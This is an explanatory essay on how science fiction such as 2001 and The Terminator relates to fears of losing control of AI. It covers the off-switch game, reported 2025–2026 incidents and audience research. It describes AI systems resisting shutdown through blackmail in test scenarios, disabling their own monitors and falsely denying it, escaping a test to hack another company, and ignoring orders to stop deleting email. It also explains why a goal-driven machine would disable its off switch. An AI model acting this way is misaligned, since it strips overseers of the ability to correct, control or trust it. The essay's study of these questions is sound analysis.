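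Yudkowsky argues that a story is a poor forecast even when its author is careful. A forecaster considers many outcomes and how likely each is, while a novelist has to choose one and fill in the details. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable as a whole. HAL's rebellion in Clarke's novel involves a secret order, a false report and a threat of disconnection, and all three together can't be more likely than any one alone. Vivid events are also easy to remember, which makes them seem more likely than they are. Someone who starts from *The Terminator* may spend their time thinking about how to fight robots and never consider quite different dangers.

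The same argument applies to comforting stories. Asimov's robots are no evidence that engineers could build reliable laws into a machine. It also applies to people who dismiss a risk because it sounds like a film. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why:

odds after hearing the story = odds before × P(story exists | danger is real) / P(story exists | danger is not real)

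If writers would have invented rebellious machines whether or not the danger was real, their stories are not evidence for or against it. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance of losing control of AI before seeing *The Terminator* should still think so afterwards. They also shouldn't lower their estimate when a critic points out that their worry resembles the film. The Royal Society explains the popularity of dystopias by saying that stories need conflict, which is a reason to think writers would have invented these machines even if the danger weren't real.

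## The view that such stories describe a real problem of control

Fiction can illustrate arguments that AI will escape control, but those arguments don't depend on it, and it isn't evidence for them. Several researchers who think the danger is real use fiction this way. They tend to dismiss *The Terminator* and prefer stories in which a machine or a spell does exactly what somebody asked.

### Wishes that come true too literally

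Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, made this argument eight years before *2001* came out. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the assumption, held by people who believed this, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. (Many Americans in Eom and colleagues' survey agreed with a similar statement about generative AI.) Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

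Wiener explained the danger with stories about magic. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and almost drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. He soon hears that his son has died in factory machinery and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener called the magic in such tales literal-minded. It grants the wish as worded and ignores what the wisher took for granted.

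Wiener warned that a machine could achieve the goal it was given and still harm the people who gave it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win under those rules and sacrifice the nation's survival.

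In these examples, people give the machine the wrong purpose and find out too late. Wiener thought that the delay mattered as much as the mistake, because machines work faster than people can follow. He compared the operators to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall because they can't feel where their limbs are. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. He concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

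### Why a machine with a goal would avoid being switched off

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has taken up Wiener's warning. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, illustrates it with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because this included his food. Russell adds a second problem, which he sums up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The reasoning goes as follows:

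1. Engineers give a robot a goal, such as fetching coffee, and it chooses the plan most likely to achieve that goal.
2. A capable robot can predict the effects of events on itself, including that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way.
3. Suppose it would succeed 95% of the time if left alone, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%.
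4. If the robot can disable the switch at no cost, its chance of success goes back up to 95%.
5. It therefore chooses the plan that includes disabling the switch, unless its goal also gives it a reason not to.

These steps don't require fear, consciousness or a wish to live, and they apply equally to a robot delivering post or proving theorems. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2008 argument by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that self-preservation is a subgoal that helps with most other goals. The paper sets this against the view that an AI system would resist being switched off only if somebody had programmed it to preserve itself.

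Some systems would lack the means or a good reason to protect their off switch. A system that has no information about the switch, or can't affect it, has no way to protect it. A system that predicts that people would notice interference and stop it may do better by leaving the switch alone, and one that will finish its task in a second has little to gain from protecting it. These exceptions become less reassuring as systems become more capable and take on longer tasks.

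### Indifferent machines and hateful ones

Russell doesn't think films are generally a good guide. In "Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?" (*Scientific American*, 2016), he called it "just silly" to expect machines to become conscious and evil of their own accord. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policymakers, likewise attributes the danger to indifference rather than malevolence. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without setting out to, and a machine with far greater intelligence might treat humans similarly if they got in the way of its goals.

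Eden therefore separates films with hateful machines, such as *The Terminator*, from *2001* and *Ex Machina*, whose machines he considers "subtler and more rational". He still prefers "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a picture of the risk. Russell is more enthusiastic about *2001* and told his audience in 2017 that the coffee problem was "exactly the plot" of the film. HAL's mission conflicts with the humans' objectives, which leads to the fight over its off switch.

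HAL does not fit the argument exactly. Loyalty to the mission is only one explanation of HAL's behaviour, and it leaves out the false fault report and HAL's apparent terror of disconnection. The humans in the film also don't all want the same thing, since mission control set the mission that endangers the crew. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* fits the argument better, because its computer has a single purpose and nobody can interfere with it, the combination Wiener had warned about.

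Fixed goals can also cause problems in much simpler systems. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Companies typically design them to maximise clicks, and Russell argues that the algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict. This is misalignment without loss of control, because the companies can still switch the algorithms off.

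### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical game to find out when a machine would let people switch it off. A robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot aims only to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that the action's value is drawn at random and only the human knows it.

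Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. On average, the three options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Letting an informed human decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by waiting, because the human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Its gain from deferring to the human is 6, the difference between waiting and the next-best option. In general, if U is the value of the action and E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs,

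gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by letting the human decide whether to switch it off, and it gains whenever it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad. The robot then has a reason to protect its off switch, because the human can use it to prevent mistakes.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 while the probability that the robot assigns to the good outcome varies. The last column shows how often the human can choose wrongly, in either direction, before deferring stops being the robot's best option.

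| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Switching itself off | Letting an informed human decide | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its own judgement gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who never makes mistakes. If the human might make a mistake, the robot does better by bypassing its off switch. HAL behaves much like this robot. It describes computers of its series as incapable of error, and it treats the crew's plan to disconnect it as a threat to the mission. A less certain machine would have taken the plan as a sign that it might be wrong, especially after its twin on Earth had concluded that it was.

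Certainty is also dangerous because it can be misplaced. If the robot is sure that the action is good but the true probability is only 60%, it will act at once, and the human will get −2 on average instead of 6.

If the human were very unreliable, the robot in the top row would switch itself off, since acting at once has a negative value, while the robots in the other rows would go ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but they reach the same general conclusion. They also point out that a robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

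Engineers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Their game lasts only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

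The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. Russell proposes building machines that have this as their only aim, start out unsure what it involves, and learn about it from people's choices. Such a machine would have no equivalent of Asimov's third law, which requires robots to protect their own existence. Russell said in 2017 that he didn't expect a quick solution, partly because people want different things. HAL would have faced that difficulty too, because mission control and the crew were on opposite sides.

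### HAL and the AI agents of 2025 and 2026

In 2018, an article for the film's fiftieth anniversary, The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence talks (and talks)*, could still state that nobody had experience of accidents caused by faulty or malicious AI. Since then, AI developers and journalists have reported many cases of AI systems acting against people's wishes, some in tests and some in ordinary use:

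- In 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in fictional scenarios, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall.
- In early 2026, an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on the safety of AI agents at Meta, kept deleting her emails after she had repeatedly told it to stop, according to Fortune (2026).
- At about the same time, an agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its work, a case covered in NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*.
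- In April 2026, Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reported a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had attacked outside systems, according to The Stepback's *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore*.
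- Also in July, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used for monitoring AI.
- In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, and that one had falsely denied it.

The October cases most resemble HAL's behaviour before the killings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. HAL likewise interferes with the people supervising it and gives them false information. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

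However, these cases differ greatly from HAL's. HAL knows that the crew intend to disconnect it and kills to prevent them. Nobody has reported that the agents in the October cases faced a shutdown, and removing a monitor is not the same as preventing a shutdown. The blackmail is closer to HAL's motive, but the engineers who could have been blackmailed were fictional. HAL also seems to have feelings and a lasting sense of identity, and an agent needs neither to remove a monitor.

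The operators also regained control more easily than Bowman does. Yue stopped her agent by hand. Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but that the company had found no changes to its public models. Few of these cases therefore count as loss of control, even by the less strict definition. Russell said at a conference in February 2026 that "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control", as quoted by NDTV, but this is a judgement about where things are heading.

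The Hugging Face attack comes closest to Wiener's account. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that OpenAI didn't notice the attack for several days. Its staff presumably had the power to shut the agents down but, like Wiener's patients with ataxia, lacked the information to know they should. Russell had warned in 2016 against relying on sealed-off machines, because nobody had yet built a firewall that was secure even against ordinary humans.

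Some people compared the incident to *The Terminator* instead. Fortune (2026) describes "Skynet Day" as the new shorthand for 22 July and says the film now looks more like a forecast. But the film's Skynet sets out to exterminate people, whereas OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to a test.

*2001* may be too reassuring in one respect, because HAL's memory is in a single compartment that Bowman can reach and take apart, while software agents can work across many computers at once. Russell also noted that one man can outwit HAL because it is clever rather than superintelligent, and added that "we might not be so lucky".

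### Did the agents go rogue?

Some experts think "rogue" is the wrong word for what happened at Hugging Face. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thinks the agent simply cheated. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking and had loosened their safeguards for the test.

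Other details suggest ordinary carelessness. Stephen Casper of Harvard told the magazine that the agent did not appear to have been well contained or well monitored. The Stepback calls many of the summer's breaches "pretty mundane" because they involved unreleased models, lowered safeguards and test environments that were less secure than people had thought. Basic security measures might have prevented some of them, whatever the models' tendencies.

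Another weakness of staged experiments is that a scenario may be chosen for its effect on policymakers. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to produce something "visceral enough to land with people". Such a scenario can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur in normal use.

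In reply to the first objection, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that an agent doesn't need malicious goals to go rogue. OpenAI wanted the agent to solve a task, he said, but hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do so. Even if the agent only did what it was asked, as the broom does in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", that is the failure Wiener had in mind.

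The objection about tests doesn't cover every case either. Yue was using her agent for her own email, and OpenAI's October cases came from internal coding jobs. These cases are less dramatic than the blackmail, but better evidence of what can happen when people give agents real work.

It still matters whether an agent is following instructions too literally or tends to evade supervision. Engineers may be able to correct the first problem with clearer instructions and firmer limits, but evasion is more serious because they depend on monitoring to discover that something is wrong. OpenAI is trying to find out which problem it has. It suggested that the October behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

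### Stories as training data

Stories about rogue AI may also affect AI systems directly, because language models are trained on text that includes them. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its model's blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic has named HAL 9000 and the Terminator as characters it doesn't want its assistant to resemble. Developers could filter such stories out, though Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* notes that a thorough filter would also remove research papers and news about misaligned AI. They can also add stories of AIs behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on such stories, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, cut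 misbehaviour of this kind to less than a third. This doesn't prove that the older stories caused the problem, since good examples might help whatever the cause. If they did contribute, real AI systems resemble HAL partly because they imitate such stories, which would make the resemblance weaker evidence that Kubrick and Clarke foresaw how AI would behave, but wouldn't make the behaviour any safer.

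## The view that fiction supplies images rather than beliefs

A third view of fiction is that people use films as shorthand for worries they have for other reasons. They can mention a story about a rogue machine without believing it. If this view is right, people would be about as worried about AI without *The Terminator*, but they would describe their worry differently.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a version of the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, contains a good example. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. He then said he didn't know where AI would end up, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

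Theusch's main concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night. *The Terminator* isn't about unemployment, so he probably didn't get this worry from the film. He also used "control" to mean his own influence over events rather than an engineer's ability to switch off an AI system. Many Britons told Cave and colleagues that they lacked such influence. People can feel powerless for political reasons too. In the same poll, according to Labow, 39% of adults said they could trust neither main party to handle AI well.

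One quotation is weak evidence, though. It has an ellipsis between the mention of the film and the remark about control, so the reporters may have cut something, and Theusch may not have connected the two as closely as the printed version implies.

### Films as one resource among several

This view draws partly on the work of the American sociologist William Gamson. *Talking Politics* (Gamson, 1992) examines conversations about affirmative action, nuclear power, troubled industries and the Arab-Israeli conflict among about forty groups of people from the Boston area who had not been to college. The participants quoted advertising slogans and referred to films, but they also drew on their own experience and that of people close to them.

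In a chapter of *Social Movements* (1995), Gamson compares a complicated public issue to a forest. The media provide maps and signposts, but many people wander off and make their own paths. People therefore use films while working out what they think, and two people can use the same film to reach opposite conclusions.

Gamson's findings also suggest that the media may matter more for opinions about AI than this comparison implies. On some issues, his groups relied mainly or entirely on the media rather than their own experience. Loss of control of AI is probably such an issue, since few people have used a machine they couldn't switch off. Gamson also found that people rarely talked about an issue in ways that were missing from the media. Films and news may therefore affect which dangers people can describe, even if they don't determine how seriously people take those dangers.

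### What British focus groups did with fiction

In *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) studied how people use fiction when they discuss new technology. They held 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales and later interviewed more than 40 of them by phone. The groups discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). AI was not one of the topics. Participants named more than 40 relevant books and films, and about half the groups mentioned Frankenstein.

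People worried least about the technology they associated most with fiction, which suggests that frightening stories were not the main cause of fear. The table also includes the researchers' count of references to fiction in six months of British press coverage.

| Technology | Press articles that mentioned fiction | Use of fiction in the groups | Worry in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Often the first source people recalled, sometimes the only one | Least |
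| Stem cells and cloning | 13% (human genetics) | Many films mentioned, but news was the main source | In between |
| GM crops | 9% | Very little apart from the word "Frankenfood" | Most |

People distrusted GM crops because they saw them as an American product that companies were imposing on Britain, and because they remembered earlier food scandals such as mad cow disease. One participant brought up "Frankenfoods" only to laugh at the idea of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

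Only one group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. They mentioned science fiction in which machines identify people on sight, and connected it with the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of September 2001. The fictional image helped them describe a danger they already had reason to fear. Other participants who thought a frightening story might come true also cited real events, such as the thalidomide scandal, the atomic bomb and the invasion of Iraq. Only one of the 20 groups clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and assumed that a clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts.

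The three technologies differ in many ways besides their place in fiction, so the comparison can't isolate fiction's effect. Everyone is familiar with food, for example, but few participants knew much about nanotechnology. Much of the fiction they recalled about nanotechnology was also hopeful, such as stories of tiny machines that heal people from the inside. They took these stories more seriously than ones about tiny robots running amok, which they found funny. Fiction may therefore have influenced their beliefs by making them more optimistic. AI is a harder case for the shorthand view, because it features in many frightening films and also worries many people.

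### The "sci-fi alibi"

Scientists and policymakers sometimes blame films when the public objects to a new technology. Kitzinger (2010) examined this habit in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, using interviews with both groups, official documents and media reports. Kitzinger argues that blaming science fiction often serves as an alibi, because it lets experts dismiss a concern as irrational without answering it. A review of earlier research found no strong evidence for many of the experts' claims about the harm fiction does.

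*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian-language review of research on AI and robots in science fiction, similarly describes fiction as a cultural frame of reference whose effect on the public is complex and depends on context. Pintér also cites Kitzinger's account of a double standard among scientists, who object to the effect of gloomy stories on the public but accept that hopeful ones inspire experts.

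Kitzinger's criticism doesn't show that films have no effect, because a claim that is convenient for experts could still be true. The criticism also applies less well to AI, because many of the people who warn about loss of control are AI researchers. They may welcome the public's concern while disliking the films people use to express it.

### Sixty interviews in Budapest

The most detailed study of how people use science fiction to think about AI is *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which is based on interviews with 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. The study excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone with a job in computing. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

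Interviewers first asked the students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one involving AI and robots, however unlikely. They asked separately what the students expected. A student could therefore describe a war with robots in detail without having to predict one.

Science fiction came up constantly:

- 50 of the 60 students mentioned it without a prompt.
- About a third used a well-known title instead of describing a bad future. One simply answered, "Like the Matrix!"
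- 8 said that science fiction had not influenced them, but 7 of those 8 brought it up unprompted anyway.
- 6 called it entirely unrealistic and 2 called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated something that had some truth in it.

Only 15 of the students said they liked science fiction. Many knew the stories second-hand, from internet jokes or conversations with friends. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

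Not all the films the students mentioned were about violent rebellion. One student described a world in which AI and robots do everything and people are no longer useful, and compared it to *WALL-E* (2008), an animated film in which humans spend their days in floating chairs while machines look after them. This is closer to passive loss of control than to anything in *The Terminator*.

"Unprompted" here means only that the interviewer had not mentioned science fiction. Someone asked to imagine a terrible future with robots will naturally think of films. By contrast, few of the Britons in Cave and colleagues' survey mentioned fiction when they described AI in their own words. The 50 out of 60 is good evidence that students turn to films when they have to imagine a disaster, but it doesn't show how often they think of films when they hear about AI.

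### The imagination gap

Vicsek and Pinter found that the students could describe bad futures vividly but struggled with good ones. They call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap" and attribute it to the many ready-made stories about disaster. More than half the students said the negative future was easier to talk about.

The good futures that students imagined tended to be vague or modest. One student said only that healthcare, education and security would be better. Others imagined robots that wash dishes or homes that respond to voice commands, which hardly differ from products already on sale. Only a few students cited hopeful science fiction, including *Star Wars* and *Her*. In Bory and his colleagues' terms, most of the bad futures were strong narratives and most of the good ones were weak.

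The gap may have causes other than fiction. People can often describe a disaster more easily than ordinary contentment, whatever the subject. Vicsek and Pinter did not ask the students to imagine good and bad futures for something that rarely appears in films, such as agriculture, so they can't show how much of the gap is specific to AI. Some students said the good future was easier to imagine because they wanted it to happen, although the researchers suspected wishful thinking.

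Vicsek and Pinter think fiction gives people not only shorthand but also plots, turning points and familiar characters, and that people find it hard to describe a future without these. They worry that people who can't picture a good future with AI will only react to dangers and never discuss what they want from the technology. They suggest backcasting, in which a group agrees on a desirable future and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

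### What the students expected

The students expected a future much less alarming than the disasters they imagined. Most thought film-like futures were unlikely to happen as shown, and typically placed them 100 to 200 years away. They thought a moderately good future, in which robots make daily life easier, was more achievable.

A few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If many people reacted this way, frightening films could make the public less worried on balance, but the study is too small to show how common the reaction is.

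In the earlier interviews, AI was mostly something the students had heard about. Several said they had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so they relied heavily on science fiction. By 2024 many had used ChatGPT or image generators, and they drew more on their own experience and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Gamson had likewise found that people value what they know from experience over what they have learned second-hand.

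Using chatbots reassured some students that the films were exaggerated, but others wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently. The researchers interviewed different people in the two periods and don't give counts for the shift. Even with random samples, a difference between two groups of 30 would have to be about 25 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

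### Whether images stay separate from beliefs

These interviews support the view that people can use a film without believing it. The students found disasters easier to picture but thought modest improvements more likely. If people expected whatever they could picture most easily, the students would have thought disasters more likely.

Still, the images may have had some effect. Vivid events tend to seem more likely, so a student who would otherwise have seen no risk of machines taking over might see a small one after years of hearing about Skynet, while still calling the films exaggerated. A single interview can't reveal such a change, because nobody knows what the student would have thought without the films.

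People's own accounts are not conclusive evidence of whether science fiction influenced them. Most of the Hungarian students said it had, while most of the British participants said it had not. Hughes and Kitzinger warn that such statements are partly a way of presenting oneself, for example as an intelligent viewer who can tell fact from fiction. People who say they never believe the newspapers often later rely on news reports in an argument. But using a story doesn't prove that it influenced someone. The seven Hungarian students who denied any influence and then mentioned science fiction may have been right if they used it only to make a point quickly.

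The sample also limits how far the findings apply. The students were young, educated and from one city, and were probably more used to discussing films critically than most people. Their references came from Western films, so the findings may hold in other countries where the same films are popular. The findings are less informative about older people or countries with different traditions of robot stories.

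### Warnings that sound like a film

Films may make real warnings about AI harder to believe, even if they don't make people believe in rebellious machines. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a genuine concern about AI because it resembles a science fiction plot. Someone who sees *The Terminator* as an exaggeration may treat a researcher's warning about loss of control the same way, without considering the reasons for it. Placing the danger 100 to 200 years away has a similar effect, because people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant.

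This is an inference from the interviews, since Vicsek and Pinter did not test whether students took a real warning less seriously because it resembled a film. Most of the students also thought there was some truth in science fiction, so they had not dismissed its concerns altogether. The last interviews took place in February 2025, before OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026, and students who had read about the escape might have thought the danger was less distant. Despite the resemblance to a film, most Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival, although some may have worried less because of it.

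## Whether watching science fiction changes opinions about AI

Vicsek and Pinter could not tell what their students would have thought about AI without the films. To find out, researchers have to compare otherwise similar people who have watched different things, most reliably by assigning at random what each person watches. Few researchers have used random assignment. Overall, experiments and surveys have found that science fiction has little or no effect on general support for AI. Almost all of these studies predate today's AI systems, and very few deal with control.

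### Pictures of Skynet

The largest experiment used pictures instead of films. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,936 American adults from NORC's probability panel in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". The researchers then varied two things at random:

- **Text:** some people read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both statements, and some read neither.
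- **Pictures:** some people saw Amazon's and Apple's virtual assistants, some saw two friendly household robots, some saw Skynet's logo with a Terminator and the villainous robot from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, and some saw no pictures.

Afterwards, the participants said how much they supported developing AI, funding it with public money and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

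The pictures alone made no clear difference to support, but the text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who had read only the "progress" statement and 2.41 among those who had read only the "Pandora's box" statement. This gap means that a random person from the first group would be more supportive than a random person from the second about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the text had no effect. Neither group differed significantly from people who had read no statement.

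Pictures did seem to matter in combination with text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful statement and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one. However, the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone, so the true effect is probably smaller than the gap of 0.48 suggests. Even the least supportive group was slightly above the neutral score of 2.

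This is good evidence that adding a picture of the Terminator to a short text doesn't turn many people against AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of films, because glancing at a logo is very different from watching a two-hour film, and some participants may not have recognised the characters.

### "Killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons use the term "killer robots" for these weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The campaigners' opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for the website Good Authority.

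Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, which would have brought the films to mind. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots".

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign against the weapons was no higher when its name included "killer robots". In the later experiment, few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded that people opposed the weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves.

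Science fiction fans were an exception. People who had seen many of the films were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people were, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. Something else about fans could explain their opposition, though. The effect of question order is better evidence because the researchers assigned the order at random, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample, where a chance result is more likely.

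The experiment also can't show whether films had changed people's opinions years earlier. Someone who learned to distrust armed robots from *The Terminator* as a teenager would oppose them with or without a reminder. Still, the experiment is more relevant to control than most, because people who oppose autonomous weapons usually want a human to make the decision to kill.

### A whole film

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, randomly assigned 56 students, with an average age of 21, to watch one of two little-known films from 2012 in full. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which does not involve robots, is about journalists who investigate a man who says he can travel through time. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

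| Difference between the robot film and the other film, on a five-point scale | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| How clear an idea students had of what care robots do | +1.00 | +0.97 |
| How willing they were to use such a robot | +0.16 | +0.12 |

The film gave students a much clearer idea of care robots, and this effect lasted, but the film did not detectably change their willingness to use one. With so few students, the margin of error on the willingness result is about half a point either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

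Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film made robots more acceptable indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that the robots suited their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But random assignment supports only the first step, that the film gave students a clearer idea. The evidence for the other steps is correlations between students' answers, and a student who already liked robots would probably have answered favourably throughout. The researchers acknowledge that a clearer idea may also have put some students off.

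*Robot and Frank* is nearly the opposite of *2001*. Near the end, the robot urges Frank to erase its memory so that the police can't use it as evidence, whereas HAL begs Bowman to stop disconnecting it. Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect. Their result still suggests that people can learn from a film what a machine is like without changing their minds about whether they want one, which fits the view that fiction supplies images more than beliefs.

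Viewers may also discount what they learn from science fiction. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which people answering questions about the real world relied less on information from a story when its setting was fantastic than when it was ordinary.

### The same people six months later

Unlike experiments, surveys can follow people's own viewing habits. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 1,205 of the 1,936 participants in the March 2020 picture experiment again in September and early October. Because the two studies share a sample, they don't count as independent evidence.

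In March, people had said how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology. Brewer and colleagues scored each habit from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day) and used the scores to predict support for AI in the autumn. In simplified form, their equation was

support in autumn = constant + 0.48 × support in spring + 0.02 × science fiction + 0.10 × technology news − 0.04 × talking + other characteristics

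The equation includes support in spring so that fans' existing support for AI isn't counted as an effect of watching science fiction. It predicts that people who watched science fiction nearly every day would be only 0.06 points more supportive than similar people who rarely watched it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Following technology news nearly every day predicted a rise of 0.3 points.

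Watching science fiction did make a difference when combined with the other habits. The table gives the support predicted by Brewer and colleagues' analysis on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
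| Talks about technology nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed the news became more favourable to AI, and fans who talked about technology a lot became less favourable. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive at the time, made frightening films seem exaggerated, whereas people tended to dwell on them in conversation. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not cover which films people had watched or what they had said about them.

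These two effects work against each other in people who have both habits. According to the published coefficients, someone who followed technology news, talked about technology and watched science fiction nearly every day would be only about 0.2 points less supportive than someone who did the first two as often but rarely watched science fiction. Adding all the combinations increased the share of variation the equation explained by less than one percentage point.

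If the explanation about news is right, the effect could have reversed since then. Fans who followed the alarming news of September 2026 may now see the films as more realistic.

### How many people think of films

The March 2020 survey also included an open question about what first came to mind when people thought about AI. Brewer and colleagues found that 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up 35 times, *I, Robot* or its star Will Smith 15 times, and HAL or *2001* only 10 times, or about one respondent in 200. Far more people (554) mentioned robots in general, and some of them may have had a film in mind.

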